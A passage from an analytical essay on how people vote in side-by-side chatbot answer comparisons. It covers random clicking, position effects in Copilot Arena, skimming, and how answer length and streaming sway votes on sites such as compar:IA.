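where k is the time it takes to click, h is his reluctance to make up an answer, p is the chance that one answer is clearly worse and L is what the worse one would cost him. The other options work out as follows.

| Option | Visible skip button | Skip hidden in a menu | No skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read both and judge | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Skip | 8 | 21 | Not available |
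| Start a new chat | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Click either answer | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the user can see a skip button, he skips. If the button is in a menu or doesn't exist, he clicks at random to dismiss the prompt. The numbers are invented, but the ordering would stay the same even if they changed a lot, because reading takes a minute or more and clicking takes a second.

The advantage of the visible skip button is much more fragile. It's only two seconds, and it depends entirely on his reluctance to make up an answer. If he didn't mind doing that, clicking an answer would take 7 seconds and skipping would take 8, so a skip button wouldn't save time for a user who doesn't care about the data.

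Programmers using Copilot Arena could ignore a comparison and keep typing, and they nearly always did. However, they had less reason than ChatGPT users to click at random, because a vote also inserted code into their file.

Reading both answers is worthwhile when a bad one would waste enough time or money. With no skip button, the man should read both only if ending up with the worse explanation would waste more than about 15 minutes of his time, since 4 + 0.1 × 910 = 95 seconds. For a spreadsheet function it probably wouldn't. The woman could lose her deposit, so she should read both if she can tell which is right. If the answers differ in an important way only once in 50 comparisons, the threshold rises to about two and a half hours. Random clicking should therefore be most common when little depends on the answer, or when users have learned that the two answers are usually much the same.

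Users don't work this out at the time. They are more likely to learn from a few prompts that clicking makes them go away, and then click out of habit. This habit could carry over to the occasional comparison where reading would have been worthwhile.

The table also leaves out a fifth option, in which the man reads one explanation and clicks it if it answers his question. This takes about as much effort as clicking first and reading afterwards, and it's safer because he can still turn to the other explanation if the first is useless. A user who wants to save effort but needs the answer should usually prefer this to a blind click. Random clicking therefore makes sense mainly when the user is in too much of a hurry to read anything before dismissing the prompt, or no longer needs the answer.

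### What ChatGPT users say they do

David Young describes picking answers at random in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a post on OpenAI's forum. When he uses ChatGPT on his iPad, the two answers appear in narrow boxes that cut off a few characters at each side, so he has to scroll back and forth to read every line. When he is short of time, he writes, "I skip both answers or pick one randomly". He doesn't explain how he skips, and other users report that they can't.

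The layout Young describes makes reading the responses much harder without making it any harder to click on one. He says he wants to help improve ChatGPT and has often sent OpenAI detailed feedback, so in Krosnick's terms he seems to have had plenty of motivation before he saw the prompt. If he picks at random, less committed users with the same screen presumably do too.

He also thinks some frustrated users may be sabotaging their feedback, though he gives no examples. Someone who would normally be reluctant to make up an answer might, when that annoyed, take a small pleasure in it. Sabotage would do more harm than random clicking if the user deliberately picked the answer they thought was worse.

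In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, the poster says they delete the whole chat whenever a prompt appears because they don't want to test OpenAI's product for free. The table suggests that this takes far longer than clicking an answer, and the poster also loses the conversation. A model that counts only time and errors would not explain this choice. Deleting the chat adds no false vote, but it removes people who object to the prompt from the data.

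In *Stupid Feature*, the poster complains that the two answers were once practically the same, apart from a capital letter at the start of the first, and that at other times both were wrong. Another user in the thread finds it hard to decide between differing answers, and so reloads the page and asks ChatGPT to generate the response again. Doing this once used up the user's hourly allowance of messages. An indecisive person may therefore go to some trouble to avoid choosing, even when clicking either answer would be easier.

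These posts show that some users pick at random, delete chats and reload pages, but not how many do. People who post complaints are more annoyed than average, and someone who clicks without reading and then forgets about it has no reason to post. Complaints could overstate how many people resent the prompt and still miss most of those who click without reading. The company documents discussed earlier don't give a rate of random choices either.

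### Random picks and arbitrary picks

Young and the poster with the capital letter may both have clicked an answer for no particular reason, but Young hadn't read the answers, while the other user had read both and found neither better. We can call Young's choice a random pick and the other user's an arbitrary pick.

The company gets the same record from an arbitrary pick as from a random pick made to dismiss the prompt. But readers pick arbitrarily only when they see no difference that matters. If many such readers choose between the same two answers, they should split about evenly, which is a fair summary of what they think. Random picks can hide real differences in quality because they occur on any pair, including ones where a reader would have seen at once that one answer was wrong.

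Users can pick arbitrarily without satisficing. The user who posted *Stupid Feature* did everything the prompt asked and still had no preference.

Survey researchers have long called answers with no opinion behind them "non-attitudes", a term from the political scientist Philip Converse. He studied interviews that put the same political questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The interviewers told people that nobody expected them to have an opinion on everything, but many still gave one and then gave a different one two years later. On some questions, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. Converse concluded that one group held firm views and another answered more or less at random.

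His reasoning works for any choice between two options. If a share s of people have a real preference and always repeat it, and everyone else picks at random each time, the share who give the same answer twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

Suppose a company showed users the same pair of answers on two occasions and 80% chose the same one both times. Then s, the share of users with a real preference, would be 0.6. The other 40% would have had no real preference, though half of them repeated their choice by chance. The calculation doesn't show whether that 40% read the answers, because users who read both and picked arbitrarily would repeat their choice as often as users who picked at random without reading.

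It also assumes that anyone who changes their choice had no preference to begin with. Zaller and Feldman's account of political opinions gives a reason to doubt this, because people who see real merits in both answers can choose as inconsistently as people who have no opinion.

The woman with the deposit is in a different position, because she may not know which explanation is right even after reading both. Her situation is close to that of Converse's respondents, who often had difficulty because they knew little about the issue. Neither answer seems better to her, but one may be badly wrong. She read carefully for five minutes, yet an even split among readers like her would not show which explanation to trust.

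## Position effects: choosing the first or easiest option

A user who doesn't compare two answers still has to click one, and the screen layout can determine which. When people choose an answer more or less often because of where it appears, researchers call this a position effect. The woman with the deposit reads from left to right, so she will probably start with the explanation on the left. If she finds it convincing, she may click it without reading the other. In that case, she might well have clicked the other explanation if the product had put it on the left.

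### Early options on a card, late options on the phone

Survey researchers measure position effects by giving different people the same options in different orders. In a primacy effect, people choose an option more often when it comes early in the list, and in a recency effect, when it comes late.

Krosnick and Alwin's *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987) analyses an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey. Interviewers showed American adults a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable for a child to have. 905 people saw the qualities in the usual order, and 446 saw them in reverse.

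| Quality | Place in usual order | Share choosing it | Place in reversed order | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 13th | 10.1% |
| Honesty | 3rd | 65.7% | 11th | 48.4% |
| Sound judgment | 5th | 38.6% | 9th | 40.8% |
| Consideration for others | 11th | 24.9% | 3rd | 39.5% |
| Being a good student | 13th | 6.5% | 1st | 16.4% |

Honesty was the most popular choice in both orders, so people weren't just picking from the top of the card. But good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh when it moved to the bottom. People were not assigned to the two orders purely at random, and those who saw the usual order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin think this made the effect look smaller than it was, because the effect was stronger among less educated people.

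There are several proposed explanations for primacy, the tendency to choose early options, when people read the options. The early options set a standard for judging the later ones. People also think harder about the early options, and much of that thinking is a search for reasons to choose them. By the time they reach the later options, their minds are full of thoughts about the earlier ones. Finally, someone who wants to save effort takes the first acceptable option and stops.

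When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thinking about the previous one. The final option gets the most thought, because the interviewer then waits for an answer. In the 548 Gallup telephone experiments, which all used two-option questions, Holbrook and colleagues found that people chose an option 2.2 percentage points more often on average when they heard it last. About 19% of the experiments showed a statistically significant recency effect, and under 2% showed a significant primacy effect.

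Satisficing theory predicts primacy for comparison prompts because they appear on a screen. The user also knows the question before either answer arrives and can judge one answer without waiting for the other. Holbrook and colleagues found weaker recency effects for questions that let people start forming a judgment before hearing all the options. Krosnick and Alwin expect primacy mostly in long lists where several options seem about equally suitable. A comparison prompt has only two answers, but they are often about equally suitable and can take longer to read than the card of 13 qualities in Krosnick and Alwin's study.

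Eye-tracking studies support the idea that people neglect later options. In *Eye-Tracking Data*, Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2010) recorded where respondents looked during a web survey to explain why people tend to choose the options presented first, regardless of content. Respondents were also reluctant to give attention to options that the page initially hid. On a phone, the second of two long answers may start below the bottom of the screen, where it would be hidden in much the same way.

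Höhne and Lenzner tracked the eyes of 84 people as they used rating scales that ran from "agree" to "disagree" or the reverse. People didn't read all the categories. Order effects were fairly small, and more likely with vertical scales than with horizontal ones. These findings may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot answers, because a person who has read one end of an agreement scale can guess the rest but can't guess the second chatbot answer from the first.

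### What happened in Copilot Arena

The largest position effect in a tool that people use while working comes from Copilot Arena, where programmers chose the top one of two code completions in 86% of 11,604 votes. Chi and colleagues randomised which completion went on top, so the figure would have been about 50% if position made no difference.

In an earlier blog post about the tool, Arena reported that the top completion won 82% of over 10,000 votes, compared with 86% of 11,604 in the paper. The paper's figure can't come from simply adding votes to the earlier set. If the earlier total was 10,000, the top completion's wins would have had to rise from 8,200 to about 9,980, an increase of 1,780 from only 1,604 new votes. The researchers presumably filtered or counted the votes differently for the paper, but both figures are far above 50%.

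The top completion is also easier to accept, since Tab is a simpler keystroke than Shift-Tab. Chi and colleagues therefore checked whether programmers were pressing Tab by instinct. After the completions appeared, programmers took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top one and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one. The researchers conclude that pressing Tab was not automatic.

That seems right for most votes, although half of the top choices took 6 seconds or less. But the times don't show that users read or considered both completions. Arena infers from the overall median of 7 seconds that people "are indeed reading the completions", and Chi and colleagues go further in the main text of their paper, taking it as a sign that users considered both.

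At 240 words a minute, someone can read 24 words of ordinary prose in 6 seconds. This is only a rough guide, because code is different from prose and completions vary from a few characters to a default maximum of 20 lines. Six seconds is enough to read a short completion and check that it fits, and may be enough to read two very short ones. Programmers may not have been reading for all of that time, because Copilot Arena offers completions when they pause, and people often pause to think.

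The gap between 6 seconds for the top completion and 9 for the bottom one is more informative. If programmers always read both completions before choosing, the two times should be about the same, because the order was random and holding down Shift takes only a fraction of a second. The gap is what one would expect if many of them read the top completion, accepted it if it was good enough, and looked at the bottom one only if it wasn't.

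Chi and colleagues also measured how similar the two completions were, character by character. Nearly identical pieces of code take longer to tell apart, so people who compare them should slow down as the similarity increases. Programmers who chose the bottom completion did slow down, but those who chose the top one didn't, and the researchers suggest that this second group didn't deliberate any longer. Since 86% of votes went to the top completion, this counts against their claim that users generally considered both.

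### Stopping at the first acceptable completion

Weak satisficing would produce this pattern of times. It could also produce the 86%, under a condition calculated below. Chi and colleagues don't make this calculation, which shows only what would have to be true for weak satisficing to produce their figure.

Suppose programmers accept the top completion whenever it is acceptable, and look at the bottom one only when it isn't. Let a be the chance that a completion is acceptable. Because the order is random, a is the same for both positions. Let c be the chance that the top completion is acceptable given that the bottom one is. Then

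- programmers accept the top completion with probability a
- they accept the bottom one only when it is acceptable and the top one isn't, with probability a(1 − c)
- the top completion's share of acceptances is a / (a + a(1 − c)) = 1/(2 − c)

If the two completions were never acceptable together, c would be 0 and the top one would get half the votes. If the top one were acceptable every time the bottom one was, c would be 1 and the top one would get all the votes. A share of 86% corresponds to a c of about 0.84, and Arena's earlier 82% corresponds to about 0.78.

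A c of 0.84 could be plausible even in a tool whose users ignore almost every suggestion, because c only concerns cases where the bottom completion is acceptable. In those cases, the programmer is probably looking at the screen and wants help. Both models are filling the same gap in the same code, so if one produces something usable, the other often will too. Nobody seems to have measured c, but researchers could do so by asking programmers to judge each completion separately.

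Pressing Tab out of habit, a form of strong satisficing, could also produce the 86% share. This would happen if 72% of votes came from people who pressed Tab regardless, and the other 28% came from careful comparisons that split evenly between top and bottom. Tab is a familiar key for accepting code, and Copilot Arena was designed to feel like existing completion tools.

Arena's blog post reports separate acceptance rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Flash, which are some evidence that habit is not the whole explanation.

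| Model | Accepted when on top | Accepted when at the bottom | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% | 63.3 points |
| Gemini Flash | 85.0% | 12.8% | 72.2 points |

Moving from the bottom to the top added 9 fewer points for Sonnet than for Flash. If 72% of votes were reflexive, the move should have added the same 72 points for every model, because people who vote without reading can't favor one model over another. With roughly 10,000 votes spread across nine models, chance would typically produce a difference of about 2 points. The true margin of error is larger because many votes came from the same programmers, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation for a 9-point difference.

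Arena describes it as surprising that position affected the two models differently. The stopping rule offers a simple explanation. A completion at the bottom wins only if it is acceptable and the one above it isn't, while a completion on top loses only if it is unacceptable and the one below it is acceptable. The acceptance rates therefore show how often each case occurred among pairs with at least one acceptable completion.

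| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Only this model's completion was acceptable | 23.4% | 12.8% |
| Only the rival's completion was acceptable | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| Both were acceptable | 63.3% | 72.2% |

On this reading, Sonnet was nearly twice as likely as Flash to be the only model with a usable completion. Programmers would discover this mainly when Sonnet's completion was at the bottom, because they would look there only after the top one had failed. The breakdown doesn't prove that they followed the rule, since almost any two acceptance rates can be broken down this way. The two models may also have been paired with different models.

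A third possibility is that programmers read both completions, had no preference and pressed the easier key. Copilot Arena has no button for a tie, so these votes would all go to the top completion. By the same arithmetic as before, they would have to make up about 72% of all votes. Some pairs must have been nearly the same, although the tool shows only one copy when the completions are identical. But programmers who looked for a difference and found none should have taken longer over similar pairs, and those who chose the top completion didn't.

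Stopping early fits the times and the differences between models better than either of the other explanations. The easier key could still account for some of the 86%, because the top completion is both the first one people read and the easiest to accept. Chi and colleagues don't report swapping the keys so that Tab accepts the bottom completion, which would help separate the two effects.

### Where position made little difference

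Studies in other settings have found much smaller effects. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected comparisons from paid annotators to train reward models. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Their averaged judgments favored the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This 5.1-point difference is in the opposite direction to Copilot Arena's, and most of it came from pairs where annotators thought one response was only slightly better.

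This may not be a position effect. Wang and colleagues say that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Before choosing, annotators also rated each response separately, and they rated the second one more helpful in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. A real difference in quality would explain both this gap and the gap in their choices. So would a habit of favoring the response they read last, since they presumably saw the responses in the same order for both tasks.

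Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, tested position more directly. They asked trained, paid workers in India to compare answers in ten Indian languages, and repeated 10% of the pairs with the order flipped. On average, the workers gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. They also didn't particularly favour option A or option B.

The contrast with Copilot Arena is very large. If the top option wins 86% of votes, it must win in both orders for at least 72% of pairs, so the same response can win in both orders for at most 28%. However, PARIKSHA had three workers judge each pair and took the majority verdict. If it measured consistency on those verdicts, the figure could hide some inconsistency among individual workers.

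There is also a little evidence from compar:IA, where visitors volunteer their votes and the site assigns answers to the left or right at random. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied how the way answers appear on screen affects these votes. In one subset of their data, the left answer won 50% of decisive votes when the site had freshly generated both answers, and 49% when it had taken both from storage.

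The subset contains only 363 decisive votes, including those on pairs with one fresh and one stored answer. Even if all 363 had been on fresh pairs, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way. The result rules out anything like Copilot Arena's 86%, but a lean as small as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference could easily go undetected. Several visitors had also entered each prompt in the sample, and many of the prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. Visitors can read two one-line answers at a glance, so position has little chance to affect their votes.

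| Setting | Who chose | What made them look at both | Tie allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | Programmers at work | Nothing | No | Top completion won 86% of votes |
| compar:IA | Visitors to a public comparison site | Nothing, but comparing is the site's purpose | Yes | Left answer won 50% of decisive votes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Paid annotators | Rated each response first | No | Second response preferred 5.1 points more often |
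| PARIKSHA | Paid, trained workers | Gave a spoken reason for each choice | Yes | Over 90% the same when flipped |

### What could explain the gap

Paid annotators have to examine both answers. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing between them, which would be hard to do without reading both. The PARIKSHA workers spent about five minutes on each item and recorded a spoken justification. By contrast, Copilot Arena's programmers took 7 seconds and could finish their line of code without looking at the bottom completion.

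This can't explain the result from compar:IA, which doesn't require visitors to read both answers. But people who go to a comparison site presumably expect to compare, and those who don't want to can leave without voting. A visitor with no preference can declare a tie, whereas a programmer with no preference has to accept one of the two completions or neither. The two answers are also equally easy to click.

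Layout may matter too. Copilot Arena puts one completion above the other, which makes it fairly clear where to start reading, while compar:IA puts its answers side by side. Höhne and Lenzner found a similar difference between vertical and horizontal rating scales, though the effects were much smaller. The two tools also differ in their users, tasks, keys and rules about ties, so these results can't show how much of the gap comes from layout.

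ChatGPT's comparison prompt resembles Copilot Arena in some ways and compar:IA in others. Its users are in the middle of a task, don't have to read both answers and, by their own account, can't declare a tie, all of which should make a position effect more likely. But users describe the answers as side by side, and the right-hand one is as easy to click as the left. ChatGPT's answers tend to be much longer than code completions, so users save more effort by reading only one, which could make the position effect larger than the layout alone would suggest.

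None of these studies tested people who were interrupted in a chat and shown two long answers, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown. A company could measure it quite easily by randomising which answer appears on which side and counting how often users choose the left one. It could also check whether that share rises with answer length, as the stopping rule would predict. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such a figure or disclosed whether ChatGPT randomises the order.

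### What randomising the order repairs

Suppose Copilot Arena had always put Gemini Flash on top and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the bottom. Flash would have looked like a far better model, winning about 85% of its votes to Sonnet's 23%. With a random order, each model spends about half its time in each position. Averaging each model's acceptance rates in the two positions puts Sonnet ahead, at about 55% to Flash's 49%.

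Randomising the order of the responses keeps one model from systematically benefiting from a better position. It also lets researchers measure the position effect, because differences between the models can't explain an overall departure from an even split between positions. Wang and colleagues couldn't separate the position effect from differences between models because they weren't sure that strong and weak models had supplied the first and second responses equally often. Watts and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each model equally often as option A and option B.

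But random order doesn't make any single choice more careful. Krosnick and Alwin wrote in 1987 that randomising the order for each survey respondent turns the order effect into unreliability and leaves individual answers distorted. In the same way, if the woman with the deposit clicks the left-hand explanation without reading the other, she hasn't compared them, and her vote depends on which explanation was randomly placed on the left.

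With enough votes, the effects of randomly placing answers first or second balance out in a ranking of models. They balance out much less for a single pair of answers, which may have only one vote. A developer who trains a reward model on that vote may be using a label that reflects only the answer's position, not its quality.

If users stop at the first acceptable answer, the ranking measures how often a model is acceptable rather than how often it is better, even when the order is randomised. Under this stopping rule, Sonnet and its rival were both acceptable in 63.3% of pairs, and the votes on those pairs split evenly because the order was random. Sonnet's lead of 55% to 45% comes entirely from the pairs where only one model was acceptable, which was Sonnet in 23.4% of all pairs and its rival in 13.3%.

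If Sonnet had written much better code than its rivals in every pair where both were acceptable, its share of the votes would have been the same. A company that mainly wants to avoid useless answers might not mind. But as models improve and more of their answers become acceptable, fewer votes will reflect differences in quality, however large those differences are.

Votes decided by position also make models look more alike, and this may be happening in Copilot Arena. By Chi and colleagues' estimates, DeepSeek Coder, the best of the ten models, would beat GPT-4o mini, the worst, in only about 55% of votes. The models may have been that close in usefulness, or position may have decided enough votes to hide most of a larger difference.

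Chi and colleagues left position out of their Bradley-Terry model and relied on the random order to cancel its effect. They could have added a term for the advantage of being on top and estimated it together with the models' strengths. But a single term would assume that every model gains equally from the top position, which the figures for Sonnet and Flash suggest is wrong. It also could not show which completion a programmer would have preferred after reading both.

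## Skimming long answers and judging by visible cues

Programmers using Copilot Arena chose between short pieces of code, but chatbot answers often run to several hundred words. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At that speed, two 400-word answers take 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so most would need between 2 minutes 40 seconds and just over four and a half minutes. People reading English as a second language need longer, and so does anyone who looks back to check where the answers disagree.

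Skimming is faster than ordinary reading. The reading researcher Ronald Carver put its speed at 450 words a minute, at which the two answers, 800 words in total, would take 1 minute and 47 seconds. Brysbaert finds evidence only for a difference between reading a text and scanning it, not for the five reading speeds Carver proposed. Someone who gets through the 800 words in well under two minutes has therefore probably skipped some of them.

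### How people skim text on a screen

Duggan and Payne think people skim by satisficing, which means they read a section until they are learning too little for the time it takes, then jump to the next one. Eye tracking in *Skim reading by satisficing* (2011) supported this account, and readers who directed their attention to the most important information did better on a later test of what the text meant. In *Text Skimming*, they found that skimmers spent more time on text near the start of a paragraph, near the top of a page and on earlier pages. In one of their experiments, however, skimming had no advantage over reading only the first or second half of every paragraph.

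Stopping when a text offers little new is a sensible way to get through one long document, but it could work badly for comparing two answers to the same question. The woman with the deposit has two explanations that agree up to an exception. Once she has read one, she will learn almost nothing new from the opening paragraphs of the other. If she skims as Duggan and Payne describe, she may stop before the exception, the only part that could help her choose. Duggan and Payne didn't study comparisons, so this is a prediction from their theory.

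Research suggests that people skip much of the text on web pages. For *Not Quite the Average*, Weinreich, Obendorf and colleagues (2008) recorded how 25 people used the web. Nielsen (2008) used their data in *How Little Do Users Read?* to estimate that visitors to an average page had time to read at most 28% of the words, and more likely 20%. Visitors stayed only 4.4 seconds longer for each additional 100 words, according to Right Reading's blog post about the estimate, *How much of this page will you read?* At Brysbaert's average reading speed, that is enough time to read about 17 words.

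If chatbot users behaved the same way, they would spend about 18 seconds on a second 400-word answer, enough to read about 70 words. They probably read more than this, because they asked for the answer, whereas people on the web open many pages that don't have what they want. Nielsen also calculated how much people could have read in the time they stayed, without observing what they looked at.

### What people read when they compare answers

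De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read chatbot answers before choosing between them. They paid 300 people $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of answers. The screen blurred all the text, and people had to move the mouse over words to read them. Participants were instructed to read both answers carefully, but they spent at least 0.16 seconds on only 55% of the words.

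That figure alone doesn't prove they were skimming. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used laboratory eye trackers on 24 people reading much shorter answers, which averaged 58 words and appeared one at a time. Their eyes still skipped about half the words. Rayner, Slattery and colleagues (2011), in *Eye Movements and Word Skipping During Reading*, found that a word's length and predictability strongly affect whether readers skip it. People can follow a sentence without looking directly at every short, predictable word.

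Where people skipped words is more informative than how many they skipped. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, people rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more as it went on. Skipping words like "the" can't easily explain this increase, because such words occur throughout an answer. It seems much more likely that people stopped reading, or read less closely, before they reached the end.

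Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used a setup closer to a comparison prompt. They paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to question chatbots about topics the workers had picked from a list. For some topics, two models answered side by side, and the workers had to say which answer they preferred before asking their next question. The researchers used webcams and mouse movements to estimate where the workers were looking.

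On average, these workers also paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. With longer answers, they spent more of their time on the early part and moved through the text more slowly. Individuals differed a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some reread parts of the answer, and some barely read it. Chang and colleagues had already removed 24 of their 83 workers based on how much of the text the workers looked at and how well they summarised it, so people who barely read were probably more common than the published data suggest. Webcams are also imprecise, and de Langis and colleagues chose mouse tracking partly because they don't trust webcams to follow the small eye movements of reading.

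| Study | People | Answers | What they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | 300 paid annotators | About 135 words each, side by side, blurred until pointed at | 55% of words, with most skipping near the ends |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | 24 people in a laboratory | About 58 words each, one after the other | About half the words |
| Chang and colleagues | 59 paid workers, after exclusions | Varied lengths, one alone or two side by side | More of the early part, with large differences between people |

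Everyone in these studies had agreed to judge answers, and two of the studies paid people to do it online. Chang and colleagues also required people to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. ChatGPT users have no instructions or minimum time, so more of them may skip the end of an answer. However, many of them need the answer for something, unlike Chang and colleagues' workers.

### Whether the opening counts for more

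People can look longest at the opening of an answer without giving it extra weight in their choice. Nearly everyone starts at the beginning, so if some people stop early, the opening will get the most attention even if they care equally about every sentence they read. Layout also affects where people look. The workers in Chang and colleagues' study concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but in the left-hand answer they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the lines below.

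Annotators studied by de Langis and colleagues skipped more words in the answers they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the answers they chose (15.6). This is the best evidence that early impressions affect choices. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people often recognise the worse answer early and stop reading it, which would mean that its opening decided their choice. But skipping could also cause the rejection. Someone might lose interest in an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, then choose the other one because they had read more of it.

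People who skipped the ends of answers didn't obviously make worse choices. Annotators had covered 58% of the words in pairs they agreed on and 57% in pairs they disagreed on. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm judgment quality. This is only partly reassuring, because two people who both judge by the opening will often agree. Agreement was also fairly low overall. Annotators made the same choice as the original labeller 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

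To test whether people give extra weight to openings, researchers could take an explanation answering the woman's question and put the paragraph about the exception first in some copies and last in others. If people chose the explanation more often when the exception came first, its position would be affecting their judgment. None of the three studies ran this test.

Developers could run the same test on a reward model by comparing its scores for the two copies. A higher score for the copy with the strong opening wouldn't show that the model had skimmed, because a reward model processes the whole text. The model might have learned to favor strong openings from people who skimmed, or from something else in its training. Chang and colleagues trained a reward model on where people looked and moved the mouse, but they used it to predict people's preferences and didn't test how it responds to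 a strong opening.

### Length, formatting and loading time

Someone who hasn't read to the end of two answers can still see which is longer and which has more headings. In the SEAL Showdown data, choices closely follow these visible cues. The left-hand answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so 2,000 extra tokens are roughly 1,500 words and would take over six minutes to read. It seems unlikely that many users of a chat application read all of the additional text before voting. Assuming that it makes no difference which side an answer is on, the remaining 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer answer won 77% of the decisive votes.

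These are raw win rates, and they don't show that length itself won the votes. Better models may also write longer answers. Scale AI tries to deal with this through style control, which adds the visible differences between two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁L + g₂M + g₃T)))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. L is how many more tokens A's answer has than B's, M is how many more formatting elements it has, such as headings and lists, and T is how much longer it took to load. The analyst estimates the strengths and the weights g₁, g₂ and g₃ together from the votes. Scale AI also includes terms for a general lean towards one side and for the model the user was already talking to.

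In the earlier example, users chose A over B in 60% of comparisons, which gave a gap in strength of 0.41. Now suppose A's answers are always 500 tokens longer, and votes on other pairs show that each extra 1,000 tokens adds 0.5 to the gap. Length then accounts for 0.25 of the gap, and strength accounts for the remaining 0.16. If the answers were equally long, A would win only 54% of comparisons. The weight of 0.5 is invented, because Scale AI reports the direction of each effect but not its weight.

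To estimate the effect of length, the analyst needs a model's answers to vary in length. If C beats D more often when C's answer is unusually long, the analyst attributes the extra wins to length. Scale AI found that longer answers, richer formatting and longer loading times were all associated with winning. Adjusting for length lowered the ranks of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the longest answers. Adjusting for formatting raised the scores of o3 and o4-mini, which often answered in plain text.

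However, the weight for length can't show why users preferred the longer answer. Some may have read both explanations of tenancy law and chosen the longer one because it covered the exception. Others may have just clicked the longer block of text. Both groups raise g₁ in the same way, and style control then removes the effect of both, so a model loses credit for its extra paragraphs whether they helped people or only looked impressive.

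Style control also uses the same weights for everyone and every prompt, so an additional 500 tokens counts the same in a pancake recipe as in legal advice. Longer answers may also tend to have other qualities that users like but the formula leaves out, such as a friendlier tone or a more specific example. Scale AI acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the correlations.

That caution applies especially to loading time. Scale AI suggests that users subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer. Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea on compar:IA. They estimated the effect of waiting on 80,205 votes by using delays on days when a company's servers were busy, which were unrelated to the question. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points, so any advantage from slowness itself is probably small.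 In SEAL Showdown, the slower answers may have won because the models had done more work on them.

When Chen and colleagues compared compar:IA votes on the same pairs of models, an answer twice as long as its rival won about 10 points more often than one of equal length. Visitors to a comparison site therefore also tend to choose longer answers, and not just because stronger models write more. But the researchers didn't randomise length, so, like Scale AI, they can't tell whether visitors valued the extra content.

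### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

The clearest evidence that something other than an answer's words can decide a vote also comes from compar:IA, because the site randomly changed how answers appeared.

In March 2026, the site began storing models' answers to opening questions to save money. When someone later asked a model the same question, the site randomly chose whether to request a new answer or reuse a stored one from that model. New answers appeared on screen as the model wrote them. To make stored answers look the same, the developers programmed the site to release them in about fifteen pieces with short pauses. But a fault cut the pauses short whenever the other model produced text. Half of the stored answers arrived in 0.3 seconds or less, while new answers to the same questions typically took 4.3 seconds.

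Chen and colleagues used this accident as an experiment. Between 16 March and 18 May 2026, visitors cast 1,005 decisive votes in conversations where the site could have reused at least one answer. Among answers to the same question, appearing all at once lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (margin of error about 9 points). Stored answers won only 22% of decisive votes against new ones.

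The random draw makes it unlikely that the new answers were better written. To check, the researchers looked at 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when they first streamed onto the screen and when the site reused them. The same texts won 57% of their votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared all at once.

Visitors could also attach labels to their votes. When the same text appeared all at once, visitors were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The labels were optional and chosen along with the vote, so they may show how people justified a choice they had already made. But a company that didn't know how the answers had appeared would conclude from these votes and labels that the text itself had serious faults.

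Termignon and colleagues, who described the site, had expected the reverse because they thought visitors might see fast answers as more fluent or reliable. The result is also hard to reconcile with the stopping rule that fits Copilot Arena, which is to accept the first good answer. The stored answer was complete while the other was usually still appearing, so visitors could have read it and voted, but most people who voted did not choose that way.

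Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people give credit for effort they can see. In earlier experiments, users of a travel site valued it more when it showed the search in progress, even though the results were the same. An answer that fills the screen instantly may look as if it took no work. The other is that streaming makes an answer easier to read. Text that appears gradually can hold people's attention and lead them through it, whereas they may skim a block that arrives all at once.

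The two explanations involve different kinds of low-effort judgment. If visitors judged by apparent effort, their cue was the way the text appeared, and they might have read both answers properly. If streaming made reading easier, the instant answer lost because visitors took in less of it.

Chen and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, because a stored answer differed from a new one in several ways. It arrived faster, appeared all at once, and gave people no time to follow along. The explanations also make the same predictions about everything the researchers could measure. Both predict that the instant answer loses and that slowing down an answer that is already streaming doesn't help it. The researchers found no gain from slowing it down.

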